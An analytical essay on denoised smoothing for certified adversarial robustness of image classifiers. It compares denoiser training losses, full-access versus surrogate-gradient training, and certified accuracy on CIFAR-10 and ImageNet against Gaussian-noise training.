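| CIFAR-10, DnCNN | 90 epochs, 0.78 hours | 20 epochs, 0.32 hours | 600 epochs, 9.8 hours |
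| CIFAR-10, DnCNN with 128 filters | 90 epochs, 3.05 hours | 20 epochs, 0.75 hours | 600 epochs, 26.0 hours |
| CIFAR-10, MemNet | 90 epochs, 2.13 hours | 20 epochs, 0.66 hours | 600 epochs, 20.8 hours |
| ImageNet, DnCNN | 5 epochs, 8.8 hours | 20 epochs, 36.1 to 42.3 hours | Not attempted |

On CIFAR-10 with DnCNN, the two-stage recipe took 1.1 hours in total, about a ninth as long as training from scratch. Sending gradients through the classifier, a ResNet-110, nearly doubled the length of an epoch, from 31 seconds to between 57 and 59, but the recipe was still faster overall because it needed far fewer epochs.

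A plausible reason is that the reconstruction loss gives the denoiser more to learn from at the start. Each CIFAR-10 picture provides 3,072 target pixel values for the reconstruction loss but only one label for the stability loss. An untrained denoiser also produces pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on, so the classifier's predictions are close to random and its gradients are of little use. Training on reconstruction first brings the pictures close enough to natural ones for those gradients to be useful.

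The classifier added much less time to an epoch on ImageNet. An epoch took 6,320 seconds with the reconstruction loss, 6,500 with the stability loss through ResNet-18 (3% more), and 7,620 through ResNet-50 (21% more). DnCNN processes the image at full resolution in all 17 layers, while a ResNet shrinks it early, so most of the computation is in the denoiser. Fine-tuning took four to five times as long as the first stage, mainly because it ran for 20 epochs instead of 5.

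Salman and colleagues did not train ImageNet denoisers from scratch on the stability loss because it would have taken too much computation. With ResNet-50, 600 epochs would have taken about 53 days on four V100s. Fewer would probably have been enough, because ImageNet has about 25 times as many training pictures as CIFAR-10. If the number of epochs fell in the same proportion as for the reconstruction loss, from 90 to 5, training would need about 33 epochs, or 70 hours. But three classifiers at three noise levels would have required nine such runs, not counting any search for good settings.

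On CIFAR-10, training from scratch worked significantly better with Adam followed by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) than with either optimiser alone. Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, ran for the first 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. SGD, which applies one learning rate to all weights, ran for the rest. Salman and colleagues list six schedules for the SGD phase, with starting rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 and a tenfold cut every 100, 200 or 400 epochs. For fine-tuning, they tried Adam and SGD, each at 0.0001 and 0.00001. For the reconstruction loss, they used only Adam, at 0.001.

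They then reported the best denoiser across all architectures and settings. With three architectures on CIFAR-10, this meant choosing from 18 combinations for the stability loss, 12 for fine-tuning and 3 for the reconstruction loss. Picking the best of more attempts tends to give a higher score, so part of the stability loss's lead on CIFAR-10 could come from the larger search. Training from scratch also ran for 600 epochs, compared with 110 for the two-stage recipe, and a longer fine-tuning run might have narrowed the gap between the two.

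### What was new

By 2020, other researchers had already used most parts of this training method. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, wanted a network to give nearly the same output for a picture and for a compressed, resized or cropped copy. They trained it on

L₀(x) − α Σ_j P(j|x) log P(j|x′),

where L₀ is the ordinary loss on the clean picture, x′ is a copy with Gaussian noise, P(j|x) is the probability of class j, and α sets the weight of the stability term. They applied L₀ only to clean pictures because training on noisy ones in the ordinary way made the network worse at its main task. On an image-ranking test, its score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 at σ = 0.1 and 5,065 at σ = 0.2.

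Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) first obtained a certificate from stability training in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, by also adding noise at test time. They derived a certified radius from the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Cohen and colleagues later derived a tight formula for the radius. Like Zheng and colleagues, Li and colleagues changed the classifier's own weights.

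In denoised smoothing, the stability loss works without L₀ because the classifier is frozen. Stability training needs L₀ because the classifier could otherwise minimize the stability term by giving every picture the same label with full confidence. In denoised smoothing, the frozen classifier fixes the label of each clean picture in advance, so a denoiser that made all pictures look alike would have a high loss.

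The target also changed from the full list of clean probabilities to the single most likely class. Suppose the classifier's output on a clean picture is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With Zheng and colleagues' target, the gradient vanishes once the denoised picture gives the same output, whereas the single-class target keeps training the first probability towards 1. This is probably useful because a certificate depends on how often the classifier predicts the top class, though Salman and colleagues did not compare the two targets.

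The choice between stability training and ordinary training on noisy pictures can matter a lot when the classifier's weights are trainable. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), switching a ResNet-110 to stability training lowered clean accuracy by roughly 3% but raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 13%. That switch changed the whole objective, including which pictures the true-label loss applied to. Salman and colleagues' stability and classification losses differ only in the label for misclassified pictures, which is probably why they found so little difference in results.

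In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), Lecuyer and colleagues had already obtained certificates by putting a denoising autoencoder in front of a pretrained Inception v3 classifier. They added noise after the autoencoder's first layer, so they had to limit how strongly that layer could amplify a change in the input. Denoised smoothing needs no such limit because it adds the noise to the pixels. It also trains the denoiser with the classifier fixed, whereas Lecuyer and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier for 20,000 steps with the autoencoder fixed. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) returns to training the classifier, this time to cope with the slightly unnatural images that a diffusion denoiser produces.

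Liu, Wen and colleagues had already trained a denoiser through a fixed classifier for Gaussian noise in 2017, and Liao and colleagues had done so for adversarial perturbations the same year. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes the true-label version of Liao and colleagues' method as optimising the denoiser's parameters while keeping the guiding network's parameters fixed. The classification loss is the same, but with Gaussian noise in place of the adversarial perturbation.

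Three reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Salman and colleagues' paper, questioned the method's novelty. One wrote that it "looks merely like plug and play" from existing algorithms. Another said its novelty was limited given Lecuyer and colleagues' work, and the third pointed out that Li and colleagues had already used the stability loss.

In their reply to NeurIPS, Salman and colleagues called the simplicity of their method a strength. They argued that using an ordinary classifier in Cohen and colleagues' method gives poor certificates, as their tests without a denoiser showed. They agreed that their approach looked similar to Lecuyer and colleagues' autoencoder, but said the autoencoder was meant to speed up training for large models, while their denoiser was meant to certify existing classifiers. They also pointed to their comparison of several losses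 with and without access to the classifier's gradients. NeurIPS accepted the paper, partly because it presented the first provable defence that did not require retraining, but urged Salman and colleagues to clarify what they had added to earlier work.

The criticism is fair for the losses, which closely resemble earlier ones. But the combination was new, because none of the earlier methods certified robustness while leaving the classifier unchanged.

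### Is this just noise training under another name?

One reviewer objected that Salman and colleagues broke their promise to avoid retraining. They replied that they send gradients through the classifier but "only update the denoiser". That is accurate, but a sceptic could still say that the defender has trained a new noise-robust classifier and reused an old one for its upper layers. The denoiser and classifier together form one network, f(D(·)), and its classification loss is exactly the one that Cohen and colleagues used for Gaussian-noise training, cross-entropy on noisy images with true labels. The only difference in the optimisation is that the later layers stay fixed.

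The training times partly support the objection. Training an ImageNet denoiser through ResNet-50 took about 51 hours on four graphics cards, counting both stages, while Cohen and colleagues took three days to train a whole classifier. The comparison is rough because the cards differed, but a provider with full access is unlikely to save much training time by using a denoiser. The provider can, however, keep a single classifier that treats ordinary traffic exactly as before, adding only a small network for each noise level.

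The losses also don't require the denoiser's output to resemble its input, so the denoiser could learn to do most of the recognition itself. A sufficiently powerful denoiser could recognise an elephant in the noise and return the same stock picture of an elephant every time, so the frozen classifier would only have to label that picture.

How much of the recognition a denoiser can do itself depends on its design, from which the following estimates are inferred. The standard DnCNN has about 0.56 million weights, roughly 2% as many as ResNet-50. On ImageNet, each output pixel depends on only a small patch, so DnCNN could strengthen local textures that the classifier associates with a class, but it cannot combine evidence from across the picture. On CIFAR-10, it has about a third as many weights as ResNet-110 and a field of view larger than the picture, so it could do much more of the recognition.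 Training for 600 epochs without a reconstruction stage also gives it more opportunity to do so.

Salman and colleagues told the reviewers to expect their method to do at most as well as Cohen and colleagues', because it leaves the classifier unchanged. That is reasonable for small denoisers, but no theorem supports it. The denoiser adds layers to the network, so a large enough one could in principle outperform the same classifier retrained on noise.

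Moving a denoiser to a different classifier can test how closely it has adapted to the original. Liao and colleagues put a denoiser trained through Inception v3 in front of a ResNet. Against their stronger familiar attacks, the ResNet's accuracy was 38.4% without a denoiser, 71.7% with the transferred one and 72.9% with one trained through the ResNet itself. Most of what the denoiser had learned was therefore useful to both networks. Salman and colleagues found that denoisers also transferred between classifiers under Gaussian noise, though on CIFAR-10 those trained from scratch on the stability loss needed several surrogate classifiers to transfer well.

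A denoiser that returns a stock picture of each class, such as an elephant, could still transfer to another classifier, because any good classifier would recognise the pictures. But it should fail on classes missing from its training set. Liao and colleagues tested this by training a denoiser on pictures from 750 ImageNet classes and testing it on the other 250. Against the stronger familiar attacks, it raised accuracy on the unseen classes from 15.3% to 65.7%, so it had mostly learned something more general than what each class looks like. Their loss used no labels and their perturbations were adversarial, so the result may not hold for a denoiser trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with the stability loss. Withholding a few classes from that denoiser's training would show how much it had taken over recognising images from the classifier.

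## How much certified accuracy did each loss give with full access?

On CIFAR-10, denoisers trained with full access brought a frozen classifier's certified accuracy to within four percentage points of that of a classifier trained on Gaussian noise, at every radius Salman and colleagues reported. On ImageNet, the best denoisers for ResNet-50 fell 12 to 25 points short.

The CIFAR-10 classifier was a ResNet-110 that Salman and colleagues trained on clean pictures. For ImageNet, they used ready-made ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 networks from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. They smoothed the classifiers at noise levels from 0.12 to 1.00 and certified each image with 10,000 votes. The tables below show certified accuracy in percent, with the standard accuracy of the same smoothed classifier in brackets. Each cell is the best result over all noise levels and training settings.

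CIFAR-10, ResNet-110:

| Radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, full access | Gaussian-noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7 (10) | 56 (72) | 59 (77) |
| 0.5 | 3 (9) | 41 (62) | 45 (77) |
| 0.75 | 0 (9) | 28 (62) | 31 (65) |
| 1.0 | 0 (16) | 19 (44) | 21 (65) |
| 1.25 | 0 (16) | 16 (42) | 18 (45) |
| 1.5 | 0 (16) | 13 (44) | 13 (45) |

ImageNet, ResNet-50:

| Radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, full access | Gaussian-noise training |
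|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 (49) | 50 (67) | 62 (70) |
| 0.5 | 4 (12) | 33 (60) | 52 (70) |
| 0.75 | 2 (12) | 20 (60) | 45 (62) |
| 1.0 | 0 (0) | 14 (38) | 39 (62) |
| 1.25 | 0 (0) | 11 (38) | 34 (62) |
| 1.5 | 0 (0) | 6 (38) | 29 (50) |

On CIFAR-10, the denoiser closes 90% of the gap in certified accuracy between no denoiser and Gaussian-noise training, at both radius 0.5 and radius 1.0. On ImageNet, it closes 60% of the gap at radius 0.5 and 36% at radius 1.0.

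The bottom rows of the CIFAR-10 table are weak evidence that the method works. A denoiser that returned the same grey square for every picture would certify 10% of CIFAR-10 at all of these radii. At radius 1.5, the denoiser and Gaussian-noise training both score only three points above that, so their tie means little. The rows up to radius 0.75 are better evidence. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so even the 6% at radius 1.5 reflects real recognition.

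### The order of the losses

The tables report only the best denoiser, whichever loss it was trained with. Salman and colleagues compared the losses in graphs of certified accuracy against radius, and the certification logs released with their code contain the underlying numbers.

On CIFAR-10, training from scratch on the stability loss gave the highest certified accuracy, ahead of STAB+MSE and the reconstruction loss alone. On ImageNet, where no denoiser was trained from scratch on the stability loss, STAB+MSE beat the reconstruction loss for all three classifiers at σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. The denoiser columns therefore probably show results for the stability loss on CIFAR-10 and for STAB+MSE on ImageNet.

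The tables also give a minimum for how much the classifier's gradients added. Training on the reconstruction loss produces the same denoiser with full or query-only access. Salman and colleagues' description implies that the best query-only results cover all the losses. If so, the reconstruction loss did no better than those results, which at radius 0.5 were 20% on CIFAR-10 and 31% on ImageNet with ResNet-50. Training through the defended classifier therefore gained at least 21 points over the reconstruction loss on CIFAR-10 and at least 2 on ImageNet. Across the six radii, the minimum gain is between 3 and 21 points on CIFAR-10 and between 1 and 4 on ImageNet.

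The true gain on ImageNet is probably larger than this minimum, because denoisers fine-tuned through a surrogate classifier generally beat the reconstruction loss there too, so the query-only figures come from them. On CIFAR-10, even the minimum is large enough to show that a denoiser trained only to restore pixels loses much of the certified accuracy available with full access at small and medium radii.

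The lead of the stability loss over STAB+MSE is harder to interpret, given its longer training and larger search for settings.

### More noise widens the gap on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10

Salman and colleagues note that their ImageNet denoisers fall further behind Gaussian-noise training as the noise level rises. The tables don't list the noise level for each cell, but a reader can infer most of them because each noise level has a largest possible radius and standard accuracy drops in clear steps as the noise grows. The comparison of standard accuracies below relies on these inferred levels and uses ResNet-34 for ImageNet because its results cover all three noise levels.

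| Noise level σ | CIFAR-10, denoiser | CIFAR-10, Gaussian-noise training | ImageNet, denoiser | ImageNet, Gaussian-noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 72 | 77 | 55 | 60 |
| 0.50 | 62 | 65 | 35 | 53 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 45 | 16 | 42 |

At σ = 0.25, the denoiser lowers certified accuracy by five points on both datasets. At σ = 1.00, the drop is one point on CIFAR-10 and 26 on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, the drop grows with σ as it does on ImageNet, from 10 points at σ = 0.25 to 24 at σ = 0.50.

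Picture size probably explains part of this. Cohen and colleagues show a hummingbird picture with noise at σ = 0.50 in two sizes, and the bird is easy to make out at 224 × 224 but not at 56 × 56. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 × 32, so at σ = 1.00 they contain little evidence of the class for any method to use. Gaussian-noise training itself falls to 45% there, which limits how far it can lead the other methods. A large ImageNet picture still contains a good deal of evidence at that noise level, spread over many pixels, and a ResNet trained on noisy pictures can learn to combine it.

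DnCNN, the only denoiser that Salman and colleagues tried on ImageNet, is poorly suited to doing the same, because each of its output pixels depends on only a 35 × 35 window of the picture. A rough calculation shows why this matters more as the noise grows. Suppose the denoiser had to reduce the noise to 0.12, where the undefended ResNet-50 still has a standard accuracy of 49%. It would need to average about 4 pixels at σ = 0.25 and about 70 at σ = 1.00. The window holds about 280 such groups at σ = 0.25 but only about 18 at σ = 1.00, which leaves very little detail for working out what a patch of the picture contains. A trained denoiser does better than plain averaging, but it is limited to the same window.

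The loss may also matter, because the best CIFAR-10 denoisers were trained from scratch on the stability loss, which left them freer to do some of the recognition in place of the classifier.

### A better classifier helps little behind a weak denoiser

The three ImageNet classifiers offer another clue. Each cell below gives certified accuracy with a denoiser first and with Gaussian-noise training second.

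| Classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 42 / 47 | 29 / 36 | 10 / 26 | 4 / 19 |
| ResNet-34 | 47 / 50 | 32 / 44 | 12 / 33 | 4 / 22 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 / 62 | 33 / 52 | 14 / 39 | 6 / 29 |

Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 16 points with Gaussian-noise training, but by 4 points with a denoiser. This would be expected if the denoiser removes information that the larger classifier could otherwise have used. The headline comparison uses ResNet-50, so it is the least favourable of the three to the denoiser. With ResNet-34 at radius 0.25, the denoiser came within three points of Gaussian-noise training even on ImageNet.

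Some of the ResNet-50 gap may come from an unusually good noise-trained classifier. Its standard accuracies of 70%, 62% and 50% are 3 to 6 points above those Cohen and colleagues published for the same architecture and noise levels. But the pattern also holds for smaller networks. Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 added 8 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with Gaussian-noise training and 3 with a denoiser.

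The denoiser led to more wrong predictions than Gaussian-noise training, and it also made the correct predictions less stable, which lowered certified accuracy further. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires the correct class to win about 98% of the votes. Of the pictures that the smoothed ResNet-50 classified correctly, 74% reached that level with Gaussian-noise training and 55% with a denoiser.

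On CIFAR-10, there is little sign that using a denoiser reduced the share of correctly classified pictures with a large certified radius. At σ = 0.50, 66% of them had a radius of at least 0.5 with a denoiser, compared with 65% in Cohen and colleagues' published figures for a classifier trained on noise at that level.

### What nobody had tried on ImageNet

The ImageNet results cover one denoiser architecture and one training recipe for each loss. The scores might have been higher with training from scratch on the stability loss, a denoiser with a wider field of view, other learning rates for fine-tuning, or a longer reconstruction stage.

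The short reconstruction stage on ImageNet doesn't obviously explain a gap of 25 points, so lengthening it may not close the gap. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so five epochs on ImageNet process 6.4 million pictures, more than the 4.5 million in 90 epochs on CIFAR-10. Including fine-tuning, the ImageNet denoisers trained on about 32 million pictures, counting repeats, compared with 30 million for the CIFAR-10 denoisers trained from scratch. ImageNet pictures are larger and more varied, though, so a similar number may still not be enough.

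No ImageNet experiment in the paper varied only one of these factors, so we can't tell from the paper which mattered most. Later work makes it unlikely that freezing the classifier was the main obstacle. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) used a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser with an off-the-shelf classifier and certified 71% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, well above the 52% that Gaussian-noise training gave ResNet-50. Their classifier was also highly accurate, so the denoiser accounts for only part of the rise from 33%.

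### How fair is the comparison?

Salman and colleagues' figures for Gaussian-noise training differ slightly from those in Cohen and colleagues' paper, which used 100,000 votes per image instead of 10,000. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues' best results at the six radii were 61, 43, 32, 22, 17 and 14%, all within two points of the later figures. On ImageNet, they certified 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 29% at 1.5, compared with 52, 39 and 29% in the later paper. If the tables used Cohen and colleagues' figures, the denoiser would be between one and five points behind on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet gap would shrink by two or three points at radii 0.5 and 1.0, far too little to close it.

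The number of votes affects some cells more than others. To certify a radius of three times σ, such as 0.75 with σ = 0.25 or 1.5 with σ = 0.50, the classifier can lose at most 3 of 10,000 votes. With 100,000 votes it could lose about 100, or 10 in every 10,000. The denoiser results for ResNet-50 at radii 0.75 and 1.5 appear to come from these combinations, because more noise would have reduced the denoiser's accuracy too much. Gaussian-noise training did best at those radii with twice as much noise, where about 93% of the votes is enough. More votes would therefore probably have helped the denoiser more than Gaussian-noise training in those two rows. Salman and colleagues say that more votes would improve all their results, and that they used 10,000 to save computation.

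At radius 0.25 on ImageNet, the bias probably favors the denoiser instead. The denoiser's best result has a standard accuracy of 67%, which suggests it used σ = 0.12. The best noise-trained ResNet-50 at radius 0.25 has the same standard accuracy as the best one at radius 0.5, which suggests both used σ = 0.25. Cohen and colleagues trained no ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.12. If Salman and colleagues didn't either, the true gap at radius 0.25 could be larger than 12 points.

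Choosing the best result for each cell also makes each method look better than any single system a defender could deploy. The four different standard accuracies in the CIFAR-10 denoiser column must come from at least four smoothed classifiers, but a defender has to choose a noise level before the images arrive. On ImageNet, a defender who chose the ResNet-50 system with 60% standard accuracy would certify 33% at radius 0.5 and 20% at 0.75, but nothing at 1.0 or above. Certifying anything at radius 1.0 would mean accepting a standard accuracy of 38%. Gaussian-noise training gives up less standard accuracy, since the classifier that certifies 39% at radius 1.0 has a standard accuracy of 62%.

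The CIFAR-10 denoiser column shows the best of 33 combinations at each noise level. If Salman and colleagues chose among them using the same test images they report results on, luck could have added a point or two, which matters when the gaps are no larger than four points. On ImageNet, there were only two denoisers to choose from at each noise level for a given classifier, one for each training recipe, so the effect there should be slight.

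Sampling error is of a similar size. The example commands in Salman's released code certify every twentieth CIFAR-10 test picture, or 500 in total. If the published figures come from samples of that size, a certified accuracy of 41% has a 95% margin of about ±4 points. The gap between the two methods would be more certain than either score if both were tested on the same pictures. If their results then differed on 10–20% of the pictures, the margin on a four-point gap would be about three to four points. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore good evidence that the denoiser comes close to Gaussian-noise training, but weak evidence of the exact gap. The ImageNet gaps are several times larger than any plausible sampling error.

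An earlier paper from the same group had trained classifiers for smoothing on adversarial examples, which gave higher certified accuracy than training on Gaussian noise alone. Salman mentions this in the account for general readers but leaves out the Gaussian-noise column, so those readers learn that a denoiser raised ResNet-50 from 4% to 33% at radius 0.5, but not that a classifier trained on noise reached 52%. For a provider able to retrain, the relevant comparison is between the denoiser and the noise-trained classifier, and in 2020 it favoured retraining on ImageNet by a wide margin.

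## What happens when gradients must come from a surrogate classifier?

Training a denoiser on the stability loss requires knowing how the classifier's output changes with each pixel, which a defender with query-only access cannot compute. Salman and colleagues instead take this gradient from a surrogate classifier, a different network whose weights the defender has. They then put the trained denoiser in front of the classifier they want to defend (the target). On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 41% with full access to 20% with a surrogate. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it fell from 33% to 31%.

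### Training without the target

The stability loss keeps its form, but a surrogate replaces the target f in it, supplying both the label for the clean image and the gradient that trains the denoiser. A defender with several surrogates can average the loss over them. After training, the defender discards the surrogates, and CERTIFY counts the votes of f(D(x + δ)) as it does with full access.

Training therefore uses no queries to the target classifier. The defender queries it only for prediction and certification, and each certificate takes 10,100 queries with Salman and colleagues' settings. The theorem allows any denoiser, so a poor surrogate cannot invalidate a certificate, but it can make the target's votes less accurate or less unanimous.

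A defender could also get the labels by querying the target classifier and use the surrogate only for gradients. On CIFAR-10 this would take 50,000 queries, one per training image, which is about as many as computing five certificates takes. It would probably help little, since Salman and colleagues found that the stability loss and the true-label loss gave comparable results with query-only access too.

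The CIFAR-10 experiment used 15 architectures trained on clean images, with ResNet-110 as the target and the other 14 as surrogates. The surrogates included two VGG networks, two Wide-ResNets, GoogLeNet, DenseNet-121 and small networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet. Six of the 14 were variants of the target's residual design. All 15 were trained on the same images, with the same random flips and crops and the same 300-epoch schedule. The defender therefore had no access to the target's architecture or weights, but did have its training data and classes.

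On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues tested ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 as targets, using the other two networks as surrogates for each. They used one surrogate at a time to save computation. For ResNet-50, the two surrogates gave roughly the same certified accuracy.

### A large loss on CIFAR-10 and a small one on ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy in percent for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with standard accuracy in brackets. As before, each cell is the best result over all noise levels and training settings.

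| Radius | CIFAR-10, query-only | CIFAR-10, full access | ImageNet, query-only | ImageNet, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 45 (81) | 56 (72) | 48 (69) | 50 (67) |
| 0.5 | 20 (68) | 41 (62) | 31 (56) | 33 (60) |
| 0.75 | 15 (21) | 28 (62) | 19 (56) | 20 (60) |
| 1.0 | 13 (21) | 19 (44) | 12 (34) | 14 (38) |
| 1.25 | 11 (16) | 16 (42) | 7 (34) | 11 (38) |
| 1.5 | 10 (16) | 13 (44) | 4 (30) | 6 (38) |

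On CIFAR-10, the query-only systems in the lower rows recognise very little, so the narrowing gap between the two settings, from 21 points at radius 0.5 to 3 at radius 1.5, is misleading. Their standard accuracy is 21% or 16%, not far above the 10% they would score by always predicting the same class. Of the pictures that the 21% system classified correctly, about 71% had a radius of at least 0.75, compared with 45% for the full-access system in the same row. Such stable votes with such low accuracy suggest that the system assigned most noisy pictures to one of a few classes.

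Training through surrogates seems to have worked on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 and largely failed above it. At σ = 0.50 and small radii, the reconstruction loss, which needs no surrogate, beat the stability loss with all 14 surrogates. Less noise works better at those radii anyway, and the 81% standard accuracy in the top row suggests that the best query-only result at radius 0.25 used σ = 0.12. The 21% system at radius 1.0 must have used σ = 0.50 or more, because no system can certify that radius at σ = 0.25 with 10,000 votes.

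The failure at higher noise also accounts for part of the gap at radius 0.5. The full-access figure of 41% probably comes from σ = 0.50, and the query-only figure of 20% from σ = 0.25. *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reran the full-access method on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 and certified 30% at radius 0.5. The rerun's standard accuracy of 72% matches Salman and colleagues' result at σ = 0.25, which suggests it used that noise level. If the 30% is representative, about half of the 21-point gap remains when both defenders use σ = 0.25. The other half arises because only the defender with full access can usefully raise the noise to σ = 0.50.

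The ImageNet losses are small for all three targets. Query-only and full-access results differed by at most one point at any radius with ResNet-34, and by up to three points with ResNet-18. Differences of this size could easily be sampling error. The reported results also slightly favor the query-only defender, who had three denoisers to choose from at each noise level (one trained on pixels and one fine-tuned through each surrogate), while the full-access defender had two.

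### Why ImageNet lost less

The experiments on large and small images also differed in several other ways, so we can't conclude from them that surrogates work well on large images and badly on small ones.

The training loss is probably the most important difference between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments. The best CIFAR-10 denoiser with full access to the classifier was trained from scratch on the stability loss, so all of its training used the classifier's gradients. On ImageNet, both settings used STAB+MSE, so changing the classifier affected only the fine-tuning, which had a learning rate of only 0.00001.

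The defender also had less to lose on ImageNet. They can always train on the reconstruction loss instead, so switching to a surrogate loses at most the points that the target's gradients had added. If those gradients added only a few points, a two-point drop would mean that a substantial part of the benefit did not transfer. Some of the benefit did transfer, since on all three ImageNet targets, denoisers fine-tuned through a surrogate generally beat those trained only on the reconstruction loss.

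DnCNN's narrow field of view on ImageNet may have helped too, because it keeps the denoiser from redrawing a whole object in the form the surrogate recognises best.

The ImageNet surrogates had the same basic design as the target classifier and were trained on the same images. The CIFAR-10 surrogates were more varied, though many were also residual networks.

A fairer comparison would be between two CIFAR-10 denoisers fine-tuned with STAB+MSE, one using gradients from the target classifier and the other using gradients from surrogates. Salman and colleagues trained both and plotted their results in separate graphs, but their tables list only the best result for each setting.

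### One surrogate or fourteen

Salman and colleagues tested how many surrogates the defender needs on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-110 as the target and four noise levels from 0.12 to 1.00. They trained denoisers with the stability loss and with STAB+MSE, using either all 14 surrogates or one.

STAB+MSE worked about as well with a single Wide-ResNet as the surrogate as with all 14 networks. When the denoiser was trained from scratch with the stability loss, using one surrogate instead of 14 clearly lowered certified accuracy on the target classifier, especially at high noise. With all 14 surrogates at σ = 0.25, though, training from scratch did better than STAB+MSE, and both did better than the reconstruction loss.

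This supports the view that the loss explains much of the difference between the datasets. A denoiser trained from scratch through one surrogate can learn to produce images that suit that particular network. As the noise increases, the noisy image constrains the output less and the surrogate influences it more.

A simple model shows how extra surrogates could help. Suppose each classifier's gradient is the sum of a part s that all classifiers share and a private part r, and that the private parts are uncorrelated. Averaging over K surrogates leaves s unchanged but divides the expected squared length of the private part by K. If ‖r‖² is four times ‖s‖², the shared part makes up 20% of the squared length of a training step with one surrogate and 78% with 14. On average, the private part doesn't help with an unseen target, but it can still lower the surrogate's loss. Since the gradient fades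 once the surrogate classifies the denoised image correctly, training through one surrogate can stall before other networks classify the image correctly. With 14 surrogates, training continues until all of them do. The private parts are correlated in real networks, so 14 surrogates would help less than this model predicts.

The experiment compared only one surrogate with 14, so it doesn't show how many are enough. It also changed the number and variety of surrogates together, so it doesn't show whether 14 copies of one architecture would do as well. The added training time depends on how the defender uses the surrogates. Running every batch through 14 classifiers as slow as ResNet-110 would lengthen DnCNN's training on CIFAR-10 from 10 hours to about 70. Picking one surrogate at random for each batch would add almost no time.

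### Why a denoiser transfers at all

Attackers have long relied on a similar kind of transfer, in which a perturbation computed on one network often fools another. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that perturbations transfer because classifiers trained on similar data learn similar features. Some of these features are brittle patterns that help predict the class but that people don't notice.

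Ilyas and colleagues drew their evidence from a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They assigned each CIFAR-10 picture a wrong class by a fixed rule, perturbed the picture slightly until a standard network predicted that class, and kept the wrong class as its label. A network trained on this set still classified 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help classify real pictures. They then trained five architectures on a set built the same way using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from this set were also fooled most often by attacks on the ResNet-50.

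A denoiser trained through a surrogate also adjusts pictures along one network's gradients, but towards the right class. Liao and colleagues' denoiser for adversarial perturbations, for example, transferred from Inception v3 to a ResNet. The test was somewhat favourable to transfer because the training data included attacks on a similar ResNet.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence about Gaussian noise in *Transferable Recognition-Aware Image Processing* (2019). They trained denoisers on ImageNet at σ = 0.1, minimising a weighted sum of pixel error and a fixed classifier's loss on the true label, and tested each denoiser with several classifiers. The table shows percentage accuracy on single noisy images.

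| Denoiser | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 55.8 | 46.7 |
| Pixel error only | 61.9 | 68.0 | 60.9 |
| Trained through ResNet-18 | 65.1 | 70.6 | 63.8 |
| Trained through ResNet-50 | 64.2 | 71.2 | 64.7 |
| Trained through DenseNet-121 | 64.2 | 70.6 | 64.3 |
| Trained through VGG-16 | 63.9 | 70.4 | 66.5 |

For every classifier, training the denoiser through any of the surrogates gave higher accuracy than training it on pixel error alone. ResNet-50's accuracy rose by 3.2 points when the denoiser was trained through ResNet-50 itself, by 2.6 when it was trained through ResNet-18, and by 2.4 when it was trained through the much less similar VGG-16. This suggests that the close similarity among the ImageNet surrogates was not the main reason Salman and colleagues lost little accuracy by using surrogates. When VGG-16 was the classifier, a surrogate recovered a smaller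 share of the gain. VGG-16's accuracy rose by 5.6 points with its own gradients but only 2.9 with ResNet-18's.

These denoisers handle milder noise than Salman and colleagues' do, keep the pixel error in the loss throughout training, and use true labels in the classifier's loss. All three differences could favour transfer. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the denoiser to match the classifier's output on the clean picture, ResNet-50 gained only 0.6 points from its own gradients, and they report no transfer between classifiers for that version.

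To explain the transfer, they measured how far an image has to move before a classifier changes its label. They used enlarged low-resolution images instead of noisy ones, and chose cases where ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 made the same mistake. ResNet-50's label changed after an average distance of 34.3 in a random direction, but after 16.5 towards the output of a network trained through ResNet-18, even though ResNet-50 was not used to choose that direction.

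Liu and colleagues conclude that the two classifiers have similar decision boundaries, because the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance to either of them. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the gap was still about three quarters of the distance to ResNet-18's boundary. The average gap was 10.5 in the trained direction, where that boundary was 14.1 away, and 25.2 in random directions, where it was 34.7 away. They also favoured agreement by choosing pictures that both networks mislabelled in the same way. ResNet-18's direction halves the distance for ResNet-50, which is better evidence for transfer.

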